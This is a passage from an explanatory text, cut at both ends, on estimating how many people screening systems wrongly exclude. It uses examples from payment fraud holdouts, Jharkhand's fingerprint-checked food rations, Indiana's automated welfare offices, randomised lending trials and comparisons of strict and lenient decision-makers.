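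The company has to wait to see whether the second payment is disputed before counting it as good, because a thief may also succeed on the second attempt. Zamir suggests waiting at least 30 days, and preferably 90, when testing fraud rules. Good payments from before the block are weaker evidence, since a thief may have taken over an honest customer's account.

A later good payment, like a vote in Wisconsin, reveals only some of the mistakes. Suppose a company blocks 10,000 customers, and 1,200 of them later make a payment that nobody disputes. If all 1,200 were honest the first time, at least 12% of the blocks were wrongful. The true share is 30% if 40% of wrongly blocked customers return and pay successfully, and 60% if only 20% do. The company could roughly estimate the return rate from customers whose payments failed for unrelated reasons, such as a technical fault, although customers suspected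 of theft may be less willing to come back.

Customers who go to a competitor and those the system blocks at every attempt never appear in this count. A stricter system can therefore produce fewer signs of error while making more errors. The company can ask some of the missing customers directly, for example by messaging a known account holder to check whether a blocked payment was theirs. Zamir warns against lifting the block automatically when the answer is yes, because a thief who controls the account would give the same answer. The method also does not work for new customers, because the company has no trusted way to contact them.

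## Comparing places with and without the system

Sampling and tracing both start from a list of people whom the system turned away, but some people never appear on one because they abandon a form, fail a check at a shop counter, or lose a benefit and never reapply, and nobody records a decision. Muralidharan, Niehaus and Sukhtankar (2025), in *Identity Verification Standards in Welfare Programs*, studied subsidised food in the Indian state of Jharkhand. Their working paper (2020, revised 2021) reports that about 15% of households with ration cards received nothing in a given month even before the state introduced fingerprint checks. Among households that never collected their food, only 1% said they did not need it. The rest had tried and failed, or had not tried because they expected to fail.

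An organisation can detect such exclusions by comparing the whole population of places that use the system with that of similar places that don't use it yet. If entitled people go without more often where the system operates, the system is probably responsible, even if its log contains no refusals.

### Randomised and staggered rollouts

Few organisations can launch a system everywhere on the same day. In a randomised rollout, the organisation draws lots to decide which areas go first. Before the remaining areas join, interviewers question a random sample of entitled people in both groups, whether or not they still use the service. Then

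added exclusion = share going without under the system − share going without elsewhere

If 18% of entitled people receive nothing in the early areas and 15% in the others, the system has added three percentage points to the exclusion rate. Among 500,000 entitled people in the early areas, that is 15,000 people. This estimate leaves out the 15% who would have gone without anyway. It is also a net figure, so a system that shuts out 5% of people and restores access to 2% has the same measured effect as one that shuts out 3% and restores access to nobody. The comparison also can't identify which individuals the system excluded.

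Drawing lots makes the two groups alike on average, but the areas also have to keep to the schedule, and the system must not affect people in areas that are still waiting. Interviewers have to be equally good at finding people in both groups. The number of areas matters as well as the number of people, because neighbours share the same shops and officials. If interviewers question m people in each area, and ρ measures how alike people in the same area are, the effective sample size is the number of interviews divided by 1 + (m − 1) × ρ. With 30 people in each of 100 areas and ρ at 0.05, 3,000 interviews are about as informative as 1,220 independent ones. Randomising individual cases would avoid this loss but miss people who never become a case.

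In a staggered rollout, the organisation chooses the order for its own reasons, so the early and late areas may differ from the start. The analyst therefore compares changes instead of levels, a method called difference-in-differences:

effect = change in areas with the system − change in areas without it

Suppose a recession begins, and enrolment in a benefit rises from 100,000 to 102,000 in the counties with a new system and from 100,000 to 120,000 in the counties without it. A manager who looked only at the first group would see growth. But if enrolment there would otherwise have grown as it did elsewhere, it is 18,000 people, or 15%, below the expected 120,000.

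The method assumes that the two groups would have kept moving together without the system, which economists call the parallel trends assumption. An analyst can check whether they moved together before the launch, but not whether they would have continued. The assumption fails if officials start with counties where need is already falling, or if another policy begins in the same places at the same time. Neither design has a comparison group once every area has joined, so the organisation has to plan the order in which areas join and collect the earlier data before it launches.

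### Fingerprint checks for food in Jharkhand

Ration card holders in Jharkhand can buy grain from a designated shop at a discount of 80% to 90%. From August 2016, the state gave these shops machines that checked buyers' fingerprints against Aadhaar, India's national identity system. A household could buy food only if it had linked at least one member's Aadhaar number to its card. After three failed fingerprint checks, a buyer could ask for a password by text message, but shopkeepers had no effective way to override the machine.

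The researchers and the state randomised the order of the rollout across 132 sub-districts in ten districts. The machines went to 87 sub-districts first, and the other 45 got them in April and May 2017. In each sub-district, the researchers chose three shops and ten households per shop from the state's list of beneficiaries, a target of 3,960 households. Interviewers reached 97% of them at least once. Because the list dated from 2015, households that the machines turned away were still in the sample.

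From January to March 2017, households in the areas that got the system early received food worth, on average, 1.2 rupees a month less than the 463 rupees received elsewhere, a difference that could easily be chance. But the number of wasted trips to the shop doubled, the cost of collecting food rose by 17%, and the share of households receiving nothing rose by 2.4 percentage points.

Muralidharan and colleagues estimate that the checks denied food to 296,000 people across the early areas and seven similar districts outside the experiment. The 95% interval around the estimated effect of 2.4 percentage points runs from about −0.3 to 5.1, so the same calculation could give any number from zero to about 630,000.

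The evidence is much stronger for the 23% of households that had not linked an Aadhaar number before the rollout. Among them, the share receiving nothing rose by ten points, with an interval of roughly five to fifteen, and the average value of their food fell by 49 rupees a month, or about an eighth. These households were poorer and less educated than the others. The unlinked households could account for nearly all of the average effect, since 23% of ten points is 2.3 points. The estimate for linked households was also 2.3 points, but too imprecise to distinguish from zero.

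The researchers found no sign that the machines failed most often where the mobile signal was weak, although critics had expected this. A log of connection failures would therefore have been a poor guide to who lost food.

### When the state cut grain deliveries

The machines also recorded how much grain each shop sold. Until July 2017, the state sent every shop enough grain each month for all its registered households, and dishonest dealers could sell whatever those households did not collect. The state then began a reform called reconciliation, deducting from each shop's deliveries the rice and wheat it should still have had in stock.

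The state counted stock from the day each shop received its machine. A dealer who had distributed 85% of each delivery for eight months would have 120% of a month's supply on record, and would receive no grain the next month. Many dealers had already sold the surplus. The state held shops in the early areas responsible for an average of 7,715 kg of grain each, compared with 3,346 kg in the late areas.

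| Change in the first month | Early areas | Late areas |
|---|---|---|
| Value of grain delivered, per household | −182 rupees | −92 rupees |
| Value of grain households received | −62 rupees | −20 rupees |
| Share of households receiving nothing | +13 points | +4.3 points |

Reconciliation began everywhere at once, so no area without it was available for comparison. Muralidharan and colleagues instead compared each group with its own trend over the previous six months. Sugar, salt and kerosene, which the state did not reconcile, showed no similar drop, so a general breakdown in supply is an unlikely explanation.

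Muralidharan and colleagues estimate that the reform cut off between 1.2 million and 1.7 million people in July 2017. They give a range because they don't know when the seven other districts received their machines. The total is 1.7 million if those districts were like the early areas (13% of 12.32 million people plus 4.3% of 2.77 million), and 1.2 million if they were like the late areas. They estimate that 1.5 million to 2 million people lost access at some point, including those the fingerprint checks had already shut out.

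The state's accounts showed only that it was delivering less grain, and officials often cited this as proof of less corruption. The digital sales records were also unreliable. They showed households collecting more grain than those households told interviewers they had received. A household that wanted grain the next month had a reason to approve a false record, because the shop's next delivery depended on its recorded sales.

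### The deleted ration cards

Households that had not linked an Aadhaar number could also lose their cards. Between October 2016 and May 2018, the state deleted 144,161 of the 2,449,610 cards (5.9%) in the ten districts, according to NewsClick, an Indian news site. The state deleted 36% of unlinked cards and 2% of linked ones. The government described the deleted cards as fake.

The researchers had drawn their sample from the older list, so it included 213 cards that the state later deleted. Only 26 of these belonged to "ghosts", households that did not exist, and the other 187 (88%) belonged to real households. If the 213 were a simple random sample, the margin of error would be about four points, and the state would have deleted the cards of roughly 120,000 to 133,000 real households in the ten districts.

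Some real households may be ineligible, so the wrongful share may be somewhat below 88%. In *Balancing corruption and exclusion*, a critique of the study, Drèze, Khera and Somanchi argue that the difference is small, because most rural households in Jharkhand qualify and the deletions had little to do with eligibility. They add that the state had refused repeated requests to publish the list of deleted cards. Outsiders therefore could not have drawn an audit sample from that list, but a sample from the earlier list served the same purpose.

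Official checks can produce a very different figure. The newspaper Deshabhimani reports that, in a later drive, officials in one Jharkhand district identified 164,237 "inactive" cardholders. They struck off 50,323, found 576 eligible, and were still reviewing the rest. By the officials' count, about 1% of the completed cases were therefore mistakes. But if "inactive" means that no one had recently bought food on the card, the list could include people whom the machines had turned away.

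### What the experiment did and did not test

Drèze, Khera and Somanchi, whose own smaller survey had found that the fingerprint checks caused "pain without gain", accepted the experimental results. But in September 2020 they published an objection to how the researchers had presented the study in newspapers and on social media. One tweet said that requiring Aadhaar had led to a "considerable reduction in leakage", meaning food that the state sent out but households never received, and showed a title page with the words "experimental evidence". The experiment had found no such reduction. The evidence for a reduction came from reconciliation, which the state had not randomised and which it abandoned after four months.

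Drèze and colleagues also disputed that corruption had fallen. They argued that the state had temporarily recovered, partly at cardholders' expense, grain that dealers had stolen earlier. They objected that the summaries used figures from the first month, when households in the early areas bore 34% of the cut in deliveries. Those households' share over all four months was 49%.

Muralidharan, Niehaus and Sukhtankar replied in October. They accepted that they should have separated the experimental results from the others, but denied any intent to mislead. They had used the first month because the state enforced its rules most closely then. They also pointed out that their critics accepted the rise in exclusion, which came from the same method as the fall in leakage. In a later comment, Drèze and colleagues responded briefly and repeated their charge that the public accounts were misleading.

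The critics were right about the label, but the dispute matters less for estimating wrongful exclusion because both sides agree that reconciliation caused a great many people to lose their food. The larger losses in the early areas are also partly experimental evidence, since chance determined which shops would have the larger recorded stocks.

The two sides still disagree about whether the harm was avoidable. Muralidharan and colleagues used the difference in stocks to estimate that if the state had ignored past surpluses, leakage would still have fallen and households would have lost nothing on average. Drèze and colleagues call this estimate very speculative. It assumes that the extra months with the machines affected later deliveries only through recorded stocks, which would be wrong if, for example, dealers had used the time to learn to falsify sales.

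The results also reflect how Jharkhand introduced the checks. The same researchers had earlier found that biometric payment cards in Andhra Pradesh reduced leakage without harming beneficiaries. That state introduced the cards over several years and let staff override failed checks. After two years, staff were still making more than half of the payments without a biometric check.

### Indiana's automated welfare offices

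In 2006, the US state of Indiana hired IBM to replace local caseworkers with call centres and online forms. *Certification and Recertification in Welfare Programs* (Wu and Meyer, 2023) reports that a single missing document could end a claim, and that the system had lost nearly 283,000 documents by early 2009. Staff often treated a mistake on a form as a refusal to cooperate, and the notices did not explain what was wrong. Call-centre workers sometimes recommended denying claims just to make their work look more timely.

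The system reached 12 counties in October 2007, 27 in March 2008 and 20 in May 2008. Indiana halted the rollout in January 2009, leaving 33 of its 92 counties without the system. Wu and Meyer compared enrolment in counties with and without the system, leaving out the two most populous counties. They looked at SNAP, TANF (which pays cash to poor families with children) and Medicaid (which pays for health care).

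| Programme | Usual time between renewals | Fall in enrolment after one year | Rise in the share leaving each month |
|---|---|---|---|
| SNAP | 6 to 12 months | 15% | 0.74 points |
| TANF | 6 months | 24% | 1.05 points |
| Medicaid | 12 months | 4% | 0.04 points (could be chance) |

TANF recipients had to prove their eligibility most often, so the system had more chances to remove them. They were also poorer than Medicaid recipients, so exit rates might have differed because of who was in each programme. To test this, Wu and Meyer looked at people who had been in all three programmes before the rollout. These people also left TANF most often and Medicaid least, so the renewal rules probably mattered more than differences between recipients.

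Indiana deliberately began with rural areas rather than choosing counties at random, and the automated counties were poorer on average. But SNAP enrolment had moved in parallel in automated and non-automated counties for 18 years, and unemployment followed similar paths before and after the launch. The system had no clear effect on enrolment in Social Security and Medicare, which IBM did not handle. But enrolment in Supplemental Security Income, another programme outside the system, fell by 2% to 3%. Wu and Meyer suggest that people had lost caseworkers who would have told them about it, but the decline could also mean that the counties were diverging for other reasons.

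The state launched the system in groups of counties, so the results may be less certain than a sample of 90 counties suggests. When Wu and Meyer accounted for this by treating the counties as six clusters, the falls in SNAP and TANF over the first three years remained significant only at the 10% level, and the fall in Medicaid was no longer significant.

The effects differed between new applicants and people renewing. People leaving SNAP in automated counties had past incomes 7.9% lower than would otherwise be expected and were 5.1% more likely to be disabled, so the system was removing needier people at renewal. New entrants were also needier than before, which suggests that the people it deterred from applying were better off. The average need of everyone still enrolled rose slightly, so a state that checked only current recipients might conclude that the system was targeting benefits well.

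Some of the damage outlasted the system. Four years after Indiana ended the contract, Medicaid enrolment in the automated counties was still 2% lower than elsewhere.

### From a fall in enrolment to wrongful exclusions

A fall in enrolment includes people the state was right to remove. In Indiana, the share of SNAP cases receiving too much money dropped sharply after 2008 compared with the rest of the country. Wu and Meyer take this as a sign that some of the people who disappeared were ineligible. The number of eligible people missing from a programme is

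eligible people missing = fall in enrolment − ineligible people removed + ineligible people newly admitted

Suppose 100,000 people would have been enrolled without the system, and only 85,000 are enrolled with it. If 5,000 of the 100,000 are ineligible and the system removed them all, then at least 10,000 eligible people are missing. If it removed none of them, at least 15,000 are missing. Both numbers are higher if the system also admitted ineligible people whom caseworkers would have caught.

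Some of the missing people were refused, while others gave up without being refused. Enrolment data cannot separate these groups, so whoever publishes the estimate should state that it covers both.

Comparing enrolment on a single date also misses people who were wrongly cut off but have since returned. If a system wrongly cuts off 1,000 people a month and each takes three months to get back, about 3,000 are missing at any time, but the system makes 12,000 wrongful exclusions a year. In *Program Recertification Costs*, Homonoff and Somerville (2021) found that most people who lost SNAP because of a late renewal interview soon returned, while a quarter stayed off for more than a year. Those who lost benefits were as needy as the average recipient.

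A state can better estimate wrongful exclusions by checking the eligibility of a random sample of people who leave in both groups of counties. Suppose the groups are the same size, and 8,000 people leave each month where the system operates and 5,000 where it does not. If reviewers find that 60% of those leaving in the first group and 40% in the second were still eligible, then about 4,800 and 2,000 eligible people are leaving each month. The system is then removing about 2,800 more eligible people a month, provided the two groups would otherwise have been alike.

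## Letting a random few through

Documents can show a reviewer whether a family still lives in the UK, but not whether a refused borrower would have repaid. Even whether a blocked payment was fraudulent can be hard to judge. *Virtual Control Group* (Tocker, 2022), a paper on fraud control by a researcher at Meta, describes manual labelling of fraud as extremely noisy. An organisation can get better evidence by letting through some of the cases its system would exclude and waiting to see what happens. In a randomised holdout, it picks those cases at random, so they resemble the others it would have excluded.

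Payment companies have long known about this idea. *Software and Methods for Risk and Fraud Mitigation* (2012), a patent application, describes a payment network that authorises a random control group of transactions regardless of its fraud rules. The network then counts the disputes among the transactions each rule would have declined. *Control traffic*, a help page from the payment company Adyen, calls the practice an industry standard. Manapat's talk, posted in 2018, is still the clearest public account of the arithmetic, although Stripe may have changed its system since.

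### How Stripe's method works

In Manapat's example, Stripe's system normally blocks any payment that scores above 50. With a holdout, the system gives each payment it would block a 5% chance of going through. It records the score, the chance of selection, the decision it would normally have made and the decision it actually made. The company then waits about 60 days for cardholders to dispute charges. Each payment let through by chance has a weight of 1 / 0.05, or 20.

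Suppose the system marks 10,000 payments for blocking but lets 500 of them, chosen at random, through. Cardholders dispute 350 as fraud, and the other 150 prove legitimate. The wrongful share is 150 / 500, or 30%, with a margin of error of four percentage points, calculated as for an audit sample. So about 3,000 of the 10,000 payments were legitimate, with a range of 2,600 to 3,400.

This estimate requires letting through 350 frauds that the system would have stopped. Letting through 1% instead of 5% would reduce that number to about 70 but widen the margin of error to nine points. A company has to accept about four times as many frauds to halve the margin.

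The precision of the estimate depends on how many would-be blocks the holdout contains, and therefore on which payments it is drawn from. Adyen draws from all transactions, most of which it would have approved anyway. Suppose a shop takes 100,000 payments a year, the system would block 1% of them, and 1% of all payments enter the holdout. Only about ten would-be blocks go through, too few for a useful estimate. The payment company can pool results from many shops, but the pooled figure may not fit any one of them.

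### Other questions the same data can answer

The holdout also shows how much fraud the model catches. Suppose the system approved another 990,000 payments in the usual way, and 1,000 of those were fraudulent. The 350 frauds in the holdout represent 7,000, so there were about 8,000 frauds in total. The model flagged 7,000 of them, a catch rate (or recall) of 87.5%. The false positive rate is 3,000 wrongly flagged payments out of 992,000 legitimate ones, or 0.3%.

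Sorting the 500 payments by score also shows what would happen if Stripe raised its limit from 50 to 70.

| Score | Let through | Legitimate | Fraudulent | Estimated legitimate, all flagged payments | Estimated fraudulent, all flagged payments |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 51 to 70 | 200 | 110 | 90 | 2,200 | 1,800 |
| Above 70 | 300 | 40 | 260 | 800 | 5,200 |

Raising the limit to 70 would admit about 2,200 more honest payments and 1,800 more frauds. Honest payments would fall from 30% to 13% of those blocked, and the share of frauds caught would fall from 87.5% to 65%. The change is worthwhile only if blocking an honest payment costs at least 82% as much as admitting a fraud (1,800 / 2,200).

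Manapat points out that a company can use one set of holdout records to test any number of models, whereas an ordinary A/B test compares two models by running both on live payments. The company should set some of the records aside for a final check, since the best of 50 models tested on the same 500 payments may have come out ahead by luck.

When the company retrains the model, it leaves out the payments it blocked, and gives each payment in the holdout a weight of 20 and every other payment a weight of 1. It uses the same weights to test the new model. The 150 legitimate payments in the holdout then count as 3,000, so the new model learns from the kind of customer whose payments the old one blocked.

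Insurers have the reverse problem, because they learn the truth mainly about the claims they investigate. *Consistency of Selection Strategies for Fraud Detection* (2025) warns that an insurer that investigates only the most suspicious claims can learn the wrong signs of fraud. It recommends choosing claims at random, with probability proportional to the predicted chance of fraud. This means investigating some honest customers whom a strict ranking would have spared.

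### Letting through fewer of the riskiest payments

A payment with a score of 100 is almost certainly fraudulent, while one with a score of 51 could easily be honest. Manapat therefore recommends letting through many payments just above the limit and very few with the highest scores, perhaps one in 1,000 or one in 10,000. Each payment's weight is still one divided by its own chance of being let through, so the estimate stays correct on average.

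The weighted estimate can be very unstable. Suppose that 8,000 flagged payments score between 51 and 80, and 35% of them are legitimate. Another 2,000 score above 80, and 5% of those are legitimate, so the true wrongful share is 29%. The company lets through 10% of the first group, or 800 payments, and 0.1% of the second, or two payments. About nine times out of ten, both of the payments from the second group are frauds and the estimate is around 28%. But if one of them is legitimate, it has a weight of 1,000, and the estimate jumps to around 38%.

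Stripe had this problem when it tracked its model's performance over a moving 90-day window. The figures jumped as single payments with very large weights entered and left the window.

Manapat suggests estimating an interval around such estimates by bootstrapping, which involves drawing thousands of new samples from the holdout records, with repeats, and measuring how much the result varies. This works well when there are plenty of records at every score. But if the only two payments scoring above 80 are both frauds, every new sample will contain only frauds above 80, and the interval will be far too narrow.

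Survey statisticians have a standard formula for dividing a limited budget between groups. If fraud is the only cost and every fraud costs the same, a payment's best chance of selection is proportional to the square root of the share of its group expected to be legitimate. In the example, the ratio between the two groups is √(35 / 5), so the company should let through lower-scoring payments about 2.6 times as often as higher-scoring ones, not 100 times as often. Rates of 8.8% and 3.3% would let through about 520 frauds, the same as before, and cut the margin of error from more than six points to about three. If high-scoring payments also tend to be larger, the company should let through fewer of them.

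### When exploration pays for itself

Engineers call it exploration when a system admits someone it would normally refuse, to learn from the outcome. Exploration can be profitable even when these admissions lose money on average.

A lender that earns $20 on a repaid loan and loses $80 on a default breaks even when 80% of borrowers repay. Suppose it knows only that one group's repayment rate is equally likely to be 90% or 60%. At the average of 75%, each loan loses $5. Lending to 20 applicants from the group would cost $100 on average, but the lender could identify the right rate from their repayments about 95% of the time. If the rate is 90%, each later loan earns $10 on average. With 1,000 more applicants to come, the information is worth nearly $5,000. With only ten to come, it is worth less than $50, so the lender should refuse the whole group.

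In *Decision-Making Under Selective Labels*, Wei (2021) worked out the best policy for decision-makers who see outcomes only for people they accept. When applicants all look alike, the policy is to accept them as long as their estimated chance of success is above a threshold. The threshold starts below the break-even point, because early acceptances also provide information, and rises as outcomes accumulate and there is less left to learn.

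In *Optimal Policies for the Homogeneous Selective Labels Problem*, an earlier version of the work, Wei (2020) proves that the lender should stop lending to the group for good when the estimate falls below the threshold. The lender then sees no new outcomes, so the estimate never changes. The result assumes that the lender values early profits more than later ones and that the group's true repayment rate is fixed. If the lender cares only about its average profit over an unlimited future, the best policies always give applicants some chance of acceptance.

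The most profitable policy can therefore still exclude a creditworthy group permanently. In the example, a group with a true repayment rate of 90% has about a 4% chance of producing 15 or fewer repayments from 20 loans. A lender that stops lending to the group after such a run never discovers its mistake, and would not notice if the group's finances improved. An organisation that wants to keep measuring wrongful exclusion needs a small permanent holdout, and should budget for it as an audit cost once the holdout no longer pays for itself.

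Exploration may reduce performance less than managers expect. In *JUBILEE* (2026), a simulated benchmark for debt collection, choosing 8% of actions at random for nine months lowered the performance score by about 0.5%. The benchmark did not measure the full effect on cash collected.

A South African lender made money by approving some rejected applicants at random. Karlan and Zinman (2008), in *Expanding Credit Access*, worked with the company, which offered four-month loans at an annual rate of 200% and suspected its branches were too cautious. Loan officers divided the new applicants they had rejected into 705 hopeless cases and 787 marginal ones. A computer then randomly chose marginal applicants for the officers to approve, with a probability of 50% for those with better credit scores and 25% for the rest. This led to 172 loans, on which the lender made an estimated profit of $32 each.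 Borrowers repaid 71.5% of these loans in full, compared with 76.4% of the loans that officers had approved in the normal way.

So refusing these applicants as a group was a mistake by the lender's own standard of profit. But the profit estimate depends on debatable assumptions about staff costs. The trial also gives no information about the 705 hopeless cases, 47% of all rejections, because none of them could be selected.

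The best size for a holdout depends on how many people the system will serve. In *Holdout sets for safe predictive model updating*, Haidar-Wehbe, Emerson and colleagues (2022) studied medical risk scores, which hospitals have to update from time to time. They prove that, under certain assumptions, the total cost with a well-chosen holdout grows in proportion to N^(2/3), where N is the number of patients. If N rises eightfold, the total cost rises fourfold and the cost per patient halves. Large organisations can therefore measure their mistakes more easily than small ones.

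### What can spoil a holdout

Thieves can exploit a holdout by retrying a payment. If each attempt has a separate 5% chance of selection, a thief who tries a stolen card ten times has a 40% chance of getting at least one payment through. Manapat's solution is to draw once per checkout session, then allow or block every payment in it. Drawing once per card or device would also stop thieves from getting another draw by starting a new session. Adyen excludes transactions from its holdout if it has refused them several times in a row.

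The estimate also depends on whether the company counts payments or people, because some people try more than once. If it blocks 100 honest customers who each try once and 100 thieves who each try ten times, 9% of the blocked payments are legitimate, but half of the blocked people are honest. The company should choose which to count before it draws the holdout, and sample by that unit.

Staff can undo the random choice. In the South African trial, a computer randomly chose 325 applicants for loan officers to approve, but the officers lent to only 53% of them, partly because the officers' pay gave them a reason to avoid risk. If they picked the safest applicants, the 71.5% repayment rate among those who got loans is too high for marginal applicants in general. About 123 of the 325 are known to have repaid in full. Had all 325 received loans, the repayment rate could have been anywhere from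 38%, if none of the applicants who got no loan would have repaid, to 85%, if all of them would have. Adyen prevents this kind of interference by keeping its holdout transactions out of manual review.

Measuring too early overestimates the wrongful share, because a fraud looks like an honest payment until someone disputes it. If only half of the 350 frauds in the earlier example have led to disputes so far, 325 of the 500 payments seem legitimate and the wrongful share appears to be 65%. Some cardholders never notice a fraudulent charge, and if 10% of the frauds go undisputed, the estimate settles at 37% instead of 30%. Customers who dispute purchases they really made make the estimate too low. The cardholder's bank may also decline a payment that the fraud system let through, and then the company learns nothing about it. Because of the wait, the result describes the system as it was two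 months ago.

A holdout also misses people who have already left. Stripe's *Payment fraud detection*, a guide for businesses, notes that customers whose payments fail at checkout often do not try again. Suppose a system blocks 3,000 honest payments and 7,000 frauds a month, and half of those honest customers give up permanently while the thieves keep trying. Later holdouts would show that 18% of blocks were wrongful, down from 30%, although the system had not improved. Theoretical work by Valdrighi and colleagues allows for such changes by letting the population respond to each new model. The best protection is to start the holdout on the day the system launches, before it has driven anyone away, and to record how many people apply or attempt to pay each month.

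### Who bears the risk

A holdout in fraud control means knowingly letting some crimes succeed. Manapat imagines a risk team that allows $10,000 worth of fraud a month. Honest customers in the holdout get to buy what they wanted. But when a cardholder disputes a charge, the payment company takes the money back from the shop, which may already have sent the goods. Shops therefore pay for much of the data that the payment company uses to improve its model. Adyen labels each holdout transaction so that shops can identify it. A company that runs a holdout should also repay the losses the holdout causes, which would give the company a reason to keep it no larger than necessary.

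Being let through doesn't always help the applicant either. Karlan and Zinman surveyed the marginal applicants six to twelve months later. Those the computer had picked for approval were 11 percentage points more likely to have a job and about six points less likely to report hunger in the household. They also scored worse on a combined measure of stress and depression, though that result narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. More than a quarter of the borrowers failed to repay in full.

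The lender did not tell applicants that chance had played a part. Wei acknowledges that some people object to any lottery in decisions this important. But the lender used the lottery only for applicants its normal process had already rejected, so nobody lost a loan they would otherwise have received. Wei's own policy avoids lotteries but treats early applicants more leniently than later ones, which is also hard to defend to someone rejected for applying a month later.

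In medicine, a holdout can deprive patients of a benefit. Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues discuss a score that predicts pre-eclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy, and helps doctors decide who should take aspirin. Because treatment prevents some cases, a model retrained on treated patients would underestimate the danger for similar women. They propose withholding the score from a random group, whose doctors would treat them as they did before it existed. They admit that this looks "ethically tenuous" but argue that having no holdout is often worse, because an inaccurate score then harms everyone instead of a limited group.

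The same argument supports holdouts in fraud control, where a company without one may keep blocking thousands of honest customers. But the argument concerns the total amount of harm and does not settle who should suffer it. A shop can agree to a holdout in its contract and accept a refund for its losses, but someone attacked by a released defendant did not agree to it, and no refund could undo the harm. If 2% of detained defendants would commit a serious violent crime when released, a holdout of 500 would lead to about ten such crimes.

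A holdout is therefore acceptable when the possible losses are small and can be compensated, as with most card payments, small loans and benefit payments, but not when a single mistake could kill or seriously injure someone outside the experiment. That rules out randomly approving gun purchases that a background check would stop, or randomly granting exemptions from the AI safety filters that block help with biological weapons. Regulations can also forbid a holdout even when the losses would be acceptable. Tocker gives this as one reason for developing statistical estimates meant to imitate a holdout without letting anyone through.

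### Safer partial versions

Many organisations can reduce the danger by limiting who can enter the holdout. Adyen excludes transactions of €2,000 or more, those from high-risk countries and those that match a shop's block list. *Adaptive bounded exploration and intermediate actions for data debiasing* (Yang, Liu and Naghizadeh, 2025) proposes a minimum score, so that a lender experiments only with applicants who fall slightly short of its normal standard. In the paper's experiments, this led to smaller losses than drawing from all rejected applicants.

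The estimate then covers only the cases that had a chance of selection. If 20% of would-be blocks are ineligible for the holdout, and 30% of the rest are wrongful, the overall wrongful share is between 24% and 44%. A limit that thieves know about can also distort the results, since they can keep their purchases just below it.

Yang and colleagues also suggest offering rejected applicants a smaller amount of credit, such as a micro-loan or a low-limit credit card. The lender risks less money but gets weaker evidence, because someone who repays $100 might still default on $5,000. In their analysis, full-sized loans correct a biased model faster, at a higher cost under certain conditions.

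Delay can limit losses too. An online marketplace could let a random few of its flagged sellers keep trading but hold back their earnings until buyers confirm the goods have arrived. Honest sellers would wait for their money but keep their customers. A benefit agency could keep paying a random group of flagged claimants while it checks their eligibility, and would risk only a few weeks of overpayments.

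A company can also ask for extra proof. Suppose it asks the 500 customers in the earlier example to confirm their identity with their bank before their payments go through. Of these, 160 succeed, and 20 of their payments later prove fraudulent. At least 140 of the 500 payments were therefore legitimate, which puts the wrongful share at 28% or more, and the company has let through 20 frauds instead of 350. The other 340 customers failed the check or gave up, and some may have been honest people who had lost a password or a phone. The check therefore gives a good lower bound on the wrongful share but almost no upper bound. If the company can accept a few more frauds, it could also let through a small random sample of those 340.

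## Inferring errors from decisions already made

An organisation that cannot let anyone through at random can still learn from its past decisions if it treated some similar people differently. For example, two judges may hear similar cases but release different numbers of defendants. How the lenient judge's extra releases behaved gives some idea of how people detained by the strict judge would have behaved if released.

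### Comparing strict and lenient decision-makers

Suppose officials A and B each decide 1,000 similar cases. A admits 70% of people, and 6% of those fail, meaning they default, miss a court date or do whatever else the organisation wants to prevent. B admits 90%, and 8% of those fail.

| | Official A | Official B |
|---|---|---|
| Admitted | 700 | 900 |
| Admitted and failed | 42 | 72 |
| Excluded | 300 | 100 |

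If B admits everyone A would, it also admits 200 others, of whom 72 − 42 = 30 fail. That is 15%, so 85% of the people A excludes but B admits would have done well. Under a standard based on risk, A was wrong to exclude them only if the organisation accepts a 15% chance of failure. In the rest of this section, an exclusion is wrongful if the person would have done well.

B also excludes 100 of the people A excludes, and nobody knows how they would have turned out. If they would all have failed, 170 of A's 300 exclusions (57%) were wrongful; if they would all have done well, 270 (90%) were. The wrongful share of B's exclusions could be anything from 0 to 100%, because nobody more lenient decided similar cases.

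The same bounds follow from a simple formula:

wrongful exclusions = exclusions + admitted people who failed − everyone who would fail if admitted

The organisation knows the first two numbers but not the third. B's records show that it is between 72, if none of the 100 people B excluded would have failed, and 172, if all of them would have. The formula therefore gives between 300 + 42 − 172 = 170 and 300 + 42 − 72 = 270 wrongful exclusions for A. This calculation doesn't require B to admit everyone A would.

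Subtracting one official's errors from the other's cancels out the unknown number, which shows that A wrongly excludes exactly 170 more people than B, even though neither total is known. D'Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, explains a more general theorem by Ben-Michael and colleagues. If a trial randomly assigns AI advice to some officials' cases and not others, it can determine how much the advice changes the number of wrongful exclusions.

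### How the comparison can go wrong

The two officials must receive similar cases. Suppose B's cases are easier, and 10% of the people B admits would have failed if B had worked on A's caseload. The bounds on A's wrongful share would then be 51% to 84% instead of 57% to 90%. Random assignment prevents this, and a rota may come close. An analyst can check whether the officials' cases are similar in recorded characteristics, but not whether they differ in ways that nobody recorded.

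The decision-maker must also affect the outcome only by admitting or excluding the person. If B sends reminders about court dates, fewer of the people B admits will miss court than if A had admitted them, and the comparison will overstate how many of A's exclusions were mistaken.

The 85% figure is correct only if B also admits everyone A would. But officials may disagree about who is risky as well as about how much risk to accept. If B would exclude 20 of the 700 people A admits, then B admits 220 people whom A excludes. Between 77% and 86% of those 220 did well, depending on how many of the 20 failed.

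The 85% is also subject to chance. With 1,000 cases each, it has a margin of error of about ten percentage points, which is wide because the estimate depends on a difference of only 30 failures.

### Testing a model on the most lenient official's cases

Contraction, a method from *The Selective Labels Problem*, uses a lenient official's records to test a model that has not yet made any decisions. The analyst takes the 900 people B admitted, ranks them by the model's predicted risk, and removes the riskiest until the number left matches the admission rate to be tested. To compare the model with A, the analyst removes the 200 riskiest, leaving 700.

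Suppose 50 of the 200 had failed. That leaves 22 failures, or 2.2% of B's 1,000 cases, compared with 4.2% for A. The model therefore appears to admit as many people as A with about half as many failures.

The wrongful share has to be calculated separately from this failure rate. The model's 300 exclusions would consist of the 200 people removed, of whom 150 did well, and the 100 people B had already excluded. Its wrongful share is therefore between 50% and 83%, depending on how many of those 100 would have done well. A supplier could truthfully advertise that the model halves failures, even though at least half of its exclusions would be wrongful.

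Contraction cannot test an admission rate above B's 90%. It also assumes that the model would exclude everyone B excluded, which may be false. D'Amour explains that the uncertainty about an untried model comes from the people it would admit but officials excluded. Suppose a model would refuse 50 borrowers whom a lender's staff accepted, 40 of whom repaid, and would accept 60 applicants whom the staff refused. The model makes 20 fewer wrongful refusals than the staff if all 60 would have repaid, and 40 more if none would have. Combining records from two groups of staff can narrow this range further than contraction does.

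### Extrapolating to a judge who releases everyone

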